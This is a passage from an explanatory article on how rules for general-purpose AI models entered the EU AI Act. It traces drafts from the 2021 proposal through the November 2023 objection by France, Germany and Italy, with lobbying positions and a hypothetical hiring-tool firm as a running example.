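# The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models: their late addition, the backlash, and whether safety advocates overreached

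## What is the EU AI Act, and how are such laws negotiated?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states, and it covers any company that wants to sell an AI product there, wherever its offices are. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have begun to apply in stages.

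Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. One short chapter, Articles 51 to 56, covers the large models underlying products like ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. The chapter was not in the Commission's proposal. Legislators added it during the negotiations, despite resistance from several governments, and the dispute over it has continued since the law was adopted. Part of that dispute is about whether people who worry about severe harm from the most capable AI asked for too much.

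### A law about uses

The Commission modelled its proposal on product-safety law. Makers of toys or medical devices must show that their products meet safety requirements before selling them in the EU, a procedure called conformity assessment. The proposal extended this procedure to AI and based a system's obligations on its purpose. Image recognition would carry heavy obligations in a surgical robot but none in an app that sorts holiday photos. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the draft, set out a plan to intervene in situations "where there is a justified cause for concern", or where the Commission could reasonably expect one soon.

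That gave four tiers. The law bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct and treating those with low scores worse. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks CVs for an employer, only after meeting requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Chatbots and similar systems have a few transparency duties, for example to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, including spam filters, carries no specific obligations.

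The law can treat a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a safety part of a product that already needs an outside check, as with the software in robot-assisted surgery. The second is when it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the law, such as hiring or credit scoring.

The proposed rules for uses of AI went through long preparation and a critical review before any politician voted on them. The Commission's 2020 public consultation drew 1,215 responses. Officials compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI regardless of risk, and chose binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for the rest. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gave this one a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and passed a reworked version in March 2021.

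### Models, systems and training compute

ChatGPT can draft a wedding speech, screen a CV or debug a program, and its maker does not know in advance which of these it will be used for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that such a technology is hard to place in any of the Act's risk tiers, because the tiers sort systems by purpose and it has no specific one.

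Legislators responded by regulating the model itself. A model is the very large set of trained numbers that turns an input into an output, and a system is the product that somebody builds around it. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, and companies can build it into many products. In the debates of 2023, most people called these "foundation models". Because it is hard to test whether a model can do "many tasks", the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market is its provider.

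Training compute is the total number of these operations, such as additions and multiplications, that computers carry out to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The Act's more important number is 10^25, a hundred times higher. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of a good AI chip in 2023, would need about 317 years to perform that many, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel. The European Commission estimates that training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros.

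The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that the Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider then takes on extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk roughly means harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Commission also counts loss of control over the model. The Act uses compute as a stand-in for capability because developers can estimate it, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

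The Act treats "high-risk systems" and "models with systemic risk" as different categories. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, so a hiring tool that a student trained on a laptop is high-risk if an employer ranks applicants with it. A model is classed as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the most advanced model on the market would stay in that class even if all its users asked it only for recipes. One product can involve both. In guidance on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), the European Commission notes that an agent may count as a high-risk system, while the autonomy and tool use of the model inside it can weigh towards designating that model as one with systemic risk.

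National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models. When people say that the EU "delayed the AI Act" in 2026, they mean the long postponements of the rules for high-risk systems.

### Who writes EU law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must then adopt the same text. Each may amend the proposal, but it fails if they cannot agree. The Council's guide *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains that the governments reach their position by having national experts go through the technical detail in a working party, while ambassadors take up the sensitive points. In Parliament, a committee does the equivalent work, led by a member called the rapporteur,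 and each of the other political groups can appoint a "shadow" rapporteur.

To pass the Council, such laws normally need the support of 55 per cent of governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have well over the 35 per cent of the population needed to block a law, and the rules require only one more government to join them.

The EU's 27 governments cannot all bargain with Parliament at once, so the country that holds the Council presidency, which rotates every six months, negotiates for them. It has a mandate and must ask the other governments when it wants more room to negotiate. Without that room, it has very little to offer Parliament. In an April 2026 note, written during talks on amending the AI Act, the presidency reported where the two sides had converged and asked the governments for "flexibilities" on five topics, including the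 wording of a new ban on sexual deepfakes (Council of the EU, 2026).

Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission bargain in closed meetings called trilogues. Trilogues do not appear in the EU treaties. Del Monte (2025) traces the practice to the early 1990s in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing for members of Parliament, and counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The negotiators work from a document with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise, which they fill in as they go. Staff settle technical points in parallel meetings. The Commission is officially there to help the other two agree, but Del Monte cites an expert who finds that it often defends its own draft like any other negotiator.

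### What a late addition misses

Once the negotiators have a deal, Parliament and the Council still have to approve it, but they seldom change it. Members of Parliament may table amendments, but any that passed would force a new negotiation with the governments. The AI Act followed this pattern. Gstrein and colleagues record that negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session, and that Parliament then approved the text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Anything that first appears in the fourth column therefore faces, in practice, a yes-or-no vote on the whole law, and outsiders have no earlier chance to comment on it.

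Outsiders can request the document while talks are going on. In a 2018 case, Del Monte reports, the EU's General Court held that Parliament may refuse access only if it gives reasons specific to the request. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into legislative secrecy in October 2023, while the AI Act was in trilogue, and concluded that the Council and the Commission were still applying the exceptions to public access too broadly. Parliament publishes its opening mandate, and drafts leak. But leaks reach lobbyists and specialist reporters long before anyone else, so what scrutiny late provisions get comes mostly from those two groups.

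The Commission assesses a proposal's impact before finalising it, according to the European Commission's *Impact assessments*, so the assessment cannot cover changes that legislators think of later. Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments, but only "when they consider this to be appropriate and necessary". The Council created a procedure for this in 2017, but no one had ever asked to use it, according to the Council of the EU's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2025). The previous year's edition (Council of the EU, 2024), which covers the year of the AI Act trilogues, also reports no requests.

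This was avoidable. In April 2023 Parliament published its own impact assessment of a different bill, on child sexual abuse online, which led some governments to ask for a second look at parts of the bill. The General Court ruled in January 2024 that legislators have no legal obligation to assess an amendment. They do need some evidence for it, though. Later that year the Court of Justice struck down a rule, added during negotiations, that required lorries to return regularly to base, because Parliament and the Council could not show what data they had relied on.

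EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, has since made the same complaint about the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended and loosened the Act in 2026. In its view, the Commission proposed the law without a robust impact assessment. If haste and thin evidence are reasons to object to the model rules, they are also reasons to object to the Omnibus.

### The parties to the dispute

Safety advocates are groups and researchers concerned mainly with severe harm from the most capable models, such as help in creating a pandemic or developers losing control of them. The best known of those involved is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that sent negotiators a position paper on general-purpose AI during the trilogues. Some people with similar worries thought the final Act did too little. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 think-tank essay, called the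 law a solid start and asked for compulsory outside evaluations before a company develops an advanced model and again before it releases one.

Digital-rights groups such as EDRi also wanted a strict law, but their concerns were police facial recognition, discrimination and surveillance. They objected early on that product-safety law is a poor tool for protecting fundamental rights. They were sometimes allied with the safety advocates, but a concession to one group did not help the other.

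Among companies, large US developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta had the most to lose from duties on the biggest models, since only a handful of companies train them. These developers have not always acted together. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show they meet the model rules, the trade site PPC Land reported.

European start-ups, especially Mistral AI in Paris, feared that the rules would entrench the American lead. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay by critics of the law, counts 40 large models from US companies in a single year against three from the EU, and argues that the Act will widen the gap. The figures are a fair measure of how far behind Europe was, but they are weak evidence about the model duties, which began to apply only on 2 August 2025, after the year they cover.

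Downstream firms, which build products on other companies' models, are far more numerous and had more mixed interests. A downstream firm that sells a hiring tool must answer for how the tool behaves, but it cannot inspect the underlying model's training or do much about the model's faults. Duties on the model's developer would shift some of that burden to the developer. The Centre for Future Generations treats this as one of the main arguments for regulating models at all, and the argument does not depend on any view about catastrophic risk.

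### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | The Council settles its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, which includes rules for foundation models |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy object to the planned rules for foundation models |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement in trilogue |
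| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans begin to apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes guidelines on the scope of the model duties |
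| 2 August 2025 | The duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the Council adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect |

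## When did rules for general-purpose models enter the Act, and who asked for them?

The rules for general-purpose models came late in the sense that the Commission had none when it ran its 2020 consultation and its impact assessment. General-purpose AI first appeared in a Council draft in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rules did not begin as a reaction to ChatGPT, as is commonly claimed. The French presidency drafted duties for developers in May 2022. Parliament added a longer and stricter list, Article 28b, in spring 2023, plausibly in response to ChatGPT.

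### What the Commission left out

The April 2021 proposal does not mention general-purpose AI, as AmCham EU, a lobby group for American companies, pointed out in its *AI Act updated position* (2022). *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes minutes of Council meetings at which the Commission at first saw no need even for a definition, "as only high-risk use is regulated". On that view, general-purpose AI needed no separate mention because the law already covered high-risk uses, whatever the technology behind them.

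Outsiders objected within four months. One early complaint came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* is dated 4 August 2021. According to a reader's summary, the *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI wanted a "complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses". It also wanted developers to consider foreseeable misuse, and harms that are slight for each person but large for a society, such as micro-targeted election advertising. FLI's example of a flawed system was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which tended to link Muslims with shootings and bombs.

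Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, described the legal problem more precisely in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. A company might adapt a general language model for decisions in a law office or a hospital. The researchers wrote that the draft Act left it unclear whether the model's developer or the adapting company had to meet the requirements, and that this could open loopholes. They asked the Commission to work out how to regulate high-risk uses of such systems "before these systems become more dominant in the market".

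### The Slovenian text, and a firm with a hiring tool

General-purpose AI entered the Act as an exemption that favoured developers. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, proposed the exemption as a new Article 52a in its text of 29 November. The think tank Open Future logged that text as *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), using the usual abbreviation for general-purpose AI. Under the article, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any duty. Anyone who then used the system for a purpose that the law covers would count as the provider, even without changing it.

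The presidency had explained its reason for this a week earlier in a progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It said that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether a product built on it complies. According to the report, several governments already doubted whether the draft divided duties sensibly among the companies in the supply chain.

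A hypothetical firm of twelve people illustrates what bothered them. It sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants, which it builds by renting a language model from a large American developer, writing instructions for the model and adding a screen for recruiters. Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, so under Article 52a the firm is the provider and must meet all the law's requirements for a high-risk system.

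| Duty on the firm | What it can do alone | What it needs from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Manage foreseeable risks | Try the tool on sample CVs; ask employers about problems | The model's known failures and the results of the developer's own tests |
| Use suitable data and check it for bias | Check any CVs it used to adapt the model | What text the model learned from, and how the developer filtered it |
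| Write technical documentation | Describe its own instructions and software | How the developer built, trained and tested the model |
| Give employers clear instructions | Explain what the ranking is for | The model's known limits |
| Allow human oversight | Let recruiters overrule the ranking | Very little |
| Ensure accuracy, robustness and security | Measure errors on its own test CVs | Whether anyone tampered with the training data; notice when the model changes |

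Suppose the firm's tests show that the model rates applicants with Muslim names lower. That would be plausible for a model of the time. *New type of powerful artificial intelligence could make EU's new law obsolete*, a Science|Business article from late 2021, reported that when Stanford researchers gave GPT-3 the opening of a joke about two Muslims walking into a bar or similar place, about two-thirds of its completions were violent. The firm can remove names before the model reads each CV, but the model may pick up the same signal from a line about volunteering at a mosque. The firm cannot retrain the model and does not know where in the training data the association comes from. Every other firm that rents the model has the same problem, which the developer could work on once for all of them.

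ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, brought the value-chain argument for duties on model developers into the debate early in 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) adopted it in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). ALLAI reasoned that if the whole burden fell on downstream companies, small ones might find compliance too expensive or technically impossible and lose access to the best models. Even with a helpful developer, they would carry full responsibility for damage without a proper way to seek redress. Jared Brown of FLI told Science|Business he also worried that, under the Slovenian text, a developer that never declared a purpose for its model might fall outside the law altogether.

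The Commission's spokesman told Science|Business that if a system counted as high-risk, its underlying technology would face "stringent regulatory scrutiny". In the hiring example, though, regulators could scrutinize the model only through a firm that cannot examine its inner workings.

Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, had a better defence of regulating uses. He belonged to the research centre whose founders had just warned the world about foundation models, so he was not speaking for industry. He told Science|Business that it is much easier to assess one self-driving car system than to decide whether a foundation model is good or bad in the abstract, and that nobody yet knew how to evaluate such models. He would have started with applications and adjusted the approach as the science improved. He also said that infrastructure is very hard to change once people have built it. Both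 points were right in 2021, but the first is a reason to delay regulating the models themselves and the second is a reason not to wait too long.

### The French draft turns an exemption into a duty

In March 2022, without waiting for the next presidency's answer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published draft articles for the Act in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). It repeated them in its May paper. Under these articles, the developer of any general-purpose system would have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and security in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". The developer would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and register the system in an EU database. Before sale, a notified body (an outside inspector authorised by a government) would check the developer's documentation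 and quality management. FLI credited Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, with an early version of the idea that the law should cover such systems by default.

FLI was asking for a lot. It defined a general-purpose system by what it can do, such as speech recognition and translation, and set no minimum size, so a small translation system could have needed the same outside inspection as GPT-3. This is reasonable evidence that safety advocates overreached, and it dates from before ChatGPT.

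France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, kept the idea of duties but weakened it. Its draft of 13 May, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced the Slovenian exemption with Articles 4a to 4c, which applied to any general-purpose system that somebody might use as a high-risk system or build into one. The developer would have to manage risks, govern its training data, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, supply instructions, and ensure accuracy and security. The draft left out human oversight and automatic logging, which depend more on the finished product. The developer would check its own compliance, with no outside inspector.

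The most useful provision for the hiring firm was Article 4b(5), which would require developers to cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on their technology and give them the information they need to comply. This requirement covers most of the right-hand column of the table.

But the draft had two broad exemptions. Article 4b's duties did not apply to small and medium-sized companies, whatever they had built. Under Article 4c, a developer of any size could also avoid those duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If our American developer adds a sentence forbidding use in recruitment and the other high-risk areas, its duties lapse, including the duty to help. The hiring firm must then find another model, or break the terms and take sole responsibility.

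Developers that stayed in faced heavy duties. The high-risk requirements refer throughout to a system's "intended purpose". A general-purpose system has none, so under the French draft, developers had to read the phrase as any possible high-risk use. Taken literally, this meant they would have had to consider hiring, credit scoring, border control and every other use on the high-risk list. The subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole", suits this clause well.

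When governments discussed the draft on 17 May 2022, some welcomed it and others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the regulation, according to the minutes that Schyns obtained.

### Opposition before ChatGPT

Companies had started lobbying by then. In April 2022 Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, said at a conference in Brussels that makers of general-purpose models should not have to comply with the high-risk rules. Google sponsored the event, and Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei was among the speakers. Schyns found that Google privately told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a July 2022 paper, Google called the requirements on data governance, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency, which had taken over that month, that the Act needed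 no section on general-purpose AI. Schyns works for a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying and describes all of this as an offensive, but the quotations come from the companies' own papers.

Ten trade associations followed on 27 September with a joint statement, organised by the software industry group BSA (2022), that asked the EU to reject the whole idea. They said it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, put near-impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI, hurt European open-source development and slow the uptake of AI. The complaint about low-risk AI was overstated, since the French articles covered only systems that could end up in high-risk uses, though that may include nearly all truly general systems. The claim that the rules "defy" a risk-based law, which the employers' federation BusinessEurope also made, depends on whether one thinks a component can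 pose a risk, as product-safety law has long assumed.

The United States government joined in October with a non-paper, an informal position paper. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reported that it went to selected officials in some capitals and to the Commission, and that it closely followed feedback Washington had sent in March. The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) said that making all providers of general-purpose AI manage risks would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because such a provider may know little about how its customers use the system or in what setting.

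The hiring firm knows how it will use the model but can't see into it, and the developer has the opposite problem, so each needs information from the other to assess the risks properly. *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, opposed covering general-purpose AI but still accepted that companies along the chain must cooperate so that the final provider can comply. The remaining dispute was whether the law should compel developers to help or leave it to contracts, where a firm of twelve people has less bargaining power.

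The American paper was less helpful on this point. It recommended deleting the information-sharing duty if it would force developers to disclose trade secrets, and otherwise clarifying it. The draft already required that cooperation protect intellectual property and confidential information "as appropriate", so clarification would probably have been enough.

### Who wanted the duties, and for what reasons

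The supporters included people who agree on little else. Shrishak and Uuk's *The EU AI law will not be future-proof unless...* (2022), a joint article by a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and a policy researcher at FLI, argued in June 2022 that the Slovenian exemption failed to address harms to fundamental rights and safety. On 25 October FLI published an open letter from ten civil society organisations, including the digital-rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom. They asked that developers and users share responsibility "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities" (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). They added that only a handful of well-resourced companies make these systems, and that several hundred applications can be built on one system, so any fault in it affects all of them.

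The next big intervention, in April 2023, had no visible link to FLI. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, led a policy brief signed by over 50 institutions and individuals. Its lead writers included Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of people who worry about AI catastrophe. She had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she lost that job over a paper on the harms of large language models. AlgorithmWatch, a German digital-rights group, backed the brief.

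These groups had different reasons. The AI Now writers and the rights groups were mainly concerned about harm that models were already doing and the data choices that produced it. They held that a company building an application cannot repair such harm effectively, so the law must cover the original developer. They also opposed the French escape clause, arguing that a developer should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. They wanted a broad definition, and the brief recommended the Council's, which includes image and speech recognition. It warned against rules that covered only chatbots and large language models.

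The argument that developers and downstream firms should share duties fairly appears in FLI's papers, the October letter, the AI Now brief and the Council's explanations. It also appealed to European governments because the developers were mostly American and the downstream firms were often European. FLI made this point openly, and in late 2021 Brown warned that the Slovenian text would make European technology companies less competitive.

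These early papers contain surprisingly little about catastrophic harm, given what FLI is best known for. In May 2022, the dangers FLI listed were extremist content, anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. FLI came closest to discussing catastrophic harm when it wrote about abilities that developers had not planned. GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs, and in March FLI predicted that larger systems would surprise people with riskier skills. In July 2023, by contrast, Brakel and Uuk (2023) opened *FLI Position Paper* with the safety threat from advanced AI.

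FLI may have tactically kept its worry about catastrophe out of the earlier papers, saving it for a friendlier audience. Or it may have used the examples that existed, because the models of 2022 could not do anything catastrophic. Either way, legislators who accepted the case for duties in 2022 accepted one about bias, reliability and who pays for compliance, so the charge that fear of catastrophe led to the model rules does not fit this period.

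Small businesses came up constantly, though mostly other people spoke for them. FLI and ALLAI said duties on developers would protect small businesses, while the ten trade associations said the same duties would damage European open-source work and innovation. The governments hedged, with telecoms ministers asking in October 2021 for lighter burdens on small companies and France then exempting such companies from the developers' duties. That exemption helps small companies that train models, but not the far larger number that build on other companies' models. It leaves those companies worse off if their supplier is small and therefore exempt.

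Copyright holders' concerns were the last to enter the drafts. The French draft and the Council drafts that followed mention only the developer's own intellectual property, which cooperation with other companies must not expose. FLI's proposed articles contain no copyright duty either. Among the drafts reviewed here, a duty to disclose copyrighted training data first appears in April 2023, after authors and artists had seen from image generators and ChatGPT what their work was being used for.

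### What the governments agreed in December 2022

The Czech presidency kept the French articles but delayed their effect. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose systems only once the Commission had adopted implementing acts, which are detailed rules that national governments help to control. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to adopt these acts, which would adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible and to how companies divide up the work.

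The Council also promised a consultation and a "detailed impact assessment" before the Commission wrote the rules, which would have met the complaint that nobody had assessed the model rules. Although this version was the most careful about evidence, it pleased few people. Bitkom objected that legislators were handing a central question to the EU's administration. Schyns, who wanted strict rules, called the delay a win for Big Tech.

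The Czech text also tightened the escape clause slightly. A developer now had to exclude "all" high-risk uses, where the French draft had said "any", which a lawyer might have read to mean that excluding one was enough. The change did not solve the hiring firm's problem with a supplier that forbids high-risk uses.

The Council's provisions on general-purpose AI predate ChatGPT. They had been in the draft since late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, and the Council of the EU's notes on the next Czech draft list only small edits to them. National ambassadors unanimously approved the whole text on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, again unanimously, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). France, Germany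 and Italy had thus all accepted duties for general-purpose AI in principle, less than a year before they objected to rules for foundation models.

### What ChatGPT changed

The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* already described the question as "hotly debated" when the best-known systems were still GPT-3 and the image generators DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. Several committees in Parliament had proposed amendments on the subject by May 2022, but legislators did not treat it as urgent. In February 2023 Schyns, who had interviewed about a dozen insiders and experts, still thought it highly likely that the EU would postpone dealing with it.

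Two months later Parliament's negotiators had a full article. ChatGPT was probably not the only reason, since they had been working on the file all along, but their work was now getting a different kind of attention. In evidence to the German parliament that May, *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), Catelijne Muller of ALLAI pointed to the models behind ChatGPT, an Italian data-protection investigation and several open letters. The best-known letter, which FLI had published in March, called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Risto Uuk of FLI wrote in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk has an interest in showing that FLI saw the gap first, but the dated drafts support his account.

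The negotiators' draft of 14 April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), replaced the Council's broad category with foundation models, which it defined as AI trained "on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The draft excluded simple multi-purpose systems. Its new Article 28b put duties on the developer of every foundation model, however customers used the model and whether the developer sold it, rented out access or released it as open source.

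Under that draft, the developer would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts, and document the risks it could not remove;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- test the model throughout development for performance, predictability, security and "corrigibility", roughly the ability of people to correct it;
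- give downstream companies documentation and instructions that they could use to comply;
- register the model in an EU database, with details of its capabilities, test results and the computing power used in training.

Developers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training data. Another clause would require "know your customer" checks like those in banking. Our hiring firm would have to hand over a copy of an identity document and promise to obey EU law before it could use a model, and the developer would then spot-check what its customers were doing.

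In return, a developer that rented out its model would generally have had to keep helping the firm for as long as it used the service. A separate Article 28a would have voided unfair terms that a larger company imposed on a small one, including terms that passed on fines under the Act. The April draft also had no exemption for developers that forbade high-risk uses.

The draft included something for every part of the coalition. Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research, and the digital-rights groups had pressed for the inclusion of risks to rights and democracy. The draft also defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", and required a new AI Office to set the threshold and keep a record of such runs. Crossing the threshold brought no extra duties, but this was an early appearance of the idea that some models should get special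 attention because of the computing power used to train them. It came seven months before the governments' revolt and eight before the final deal.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The final Article 28b dropped the customer checks and replaced the general duty to disclose copyrighted material with a requirement that developers of generative models publish a summary of it. It kept most of the other duties.

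Negotiators therefore entered the trilogues with two quite different approaches to the same problem. The Council of the EU's presidency later described both, accurately but incompletely, as attempts to share responsibilities more fairly along the value chain. A company that trained a powerful model and credibly forbade all high-risk uses would have had no obligations under the Council's special articles for general-purpose AI. Parliament's text would have imposed nearly all the listed obligations on it, even if it was a start-up a few months old.

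## Why did France, Germany and Italy oppose the rules in November 2023?

The three governments' stated objection was that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models to a code of conduct. France and Germany also each had a young AI company, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively, that they hoped would compete with OpenAI, and both companies had argued that the law should not regulate models. Their lobbying probably affected how hard the governments pushed, but it explains less well why the governments were so receptive, and it does not explain Italy's opposition.

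### From near-agreement to walkout

By October 2023, Parliament and the Council were converging on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report on lobbying, describes the top tier then under negotiation as covering "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Their developers would face regular outside vetting and independent audits, and need a strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would qualify, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

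According to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023), a deal seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October. Parliament had given up its demand for the same duties on every model. On 5 November Spain, which held the Council presidency, presented a draft that would require every developer to document its model's performance and limits and to show compliance with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and submit to audits. Negotiators still disagreed about who should set the criteria for identifying the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself.

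This proposal was already narrower than Parliament's June text, and its strict rules would have applied mainly to American companies. France and Germany rejected it anyway, with Italy's support. In the second week of November their officials told the Council's telecommunications working party that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models.

Accounts differ on the date. Kohn and van Neerven give 9 November, as does *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that reconstructs the negotiations. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a Verfassungsblog essay by the researcher Jascha Bareis, gives 10 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Parliament's team had left the room "last Friday", which was also the 10th.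 There were probably two meetings, one among the governments on Thursday the 9th and one with Parliament the next day, since a Council working party does not normally include Parliament's negotiators. Parliament's team reportedly ended its meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Zenner said the law then seemed to have "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

On Saturday 18 November, the three governments circulated a joint non-paper setting out their objection, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

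### What the three governments proposed

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a two-page paper by Italy, France and Germany, is milder than its reputation. The governments endorsed the Act as a whole and thanked Spain for seeking a compromise. They also accepted regulation of general-purpose AI *systems*, such as chatbots. They opposed binding rules for the models inside those systems because, they wrote, the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for models and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles that the G7 countries were developing. They also rejected a two-tier approach in one sentence, without giving a reason.

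The only mandatory part of "mandatory self-regulation" was the model card, a short description of a model that its developer publishes. The governments suggested that each card give the model's size, intended use and limitations, the results of studies on bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Enforcement would have started with publicity and no sanctions. A new governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and failed to correct the problem, the EU could introduce sanctions, but only after an impact assessment.

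A model card would have given the twelve-person firm with the hiring tool some useful information, but not much. The firm might have learned from the bias studies that the model marks down applicants with Muslim names. But the card's suggested contents did not include the source of the training text, and the developer would have had no stated duty to answer the firm's questions or to warn it when the model changed. If the developer had left out the bias results, the firm could have complained to the governance body, which could have named the developer publicly but not fined it.

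Bareis overstated the plan's weakness in dismissing it as "lofty ethical principles" with no external check and no sanctions. The governance body could have checked the cards and sanctions could have followed, but in practice no developer would have had to worry about a fine for years.

The distinction between models and systems also suited Mistral, which released open models for others to build on, whereas OpenAI sold ChatGPT directly to the public. Under the non-paper, OpenAI could have faced binding duties for ChatGPT while Mistral's models needed only a model card. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic paper on the Act, describes Mistral and Aleph Alpha as lobbying for broad open-source exceptions, which would have had a similar effect. But lawyers had good reasons to separate models from systems, as the final Act does, so this does not prove that the governments made the distinction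 to help Mistral.

### Replies and deadlock

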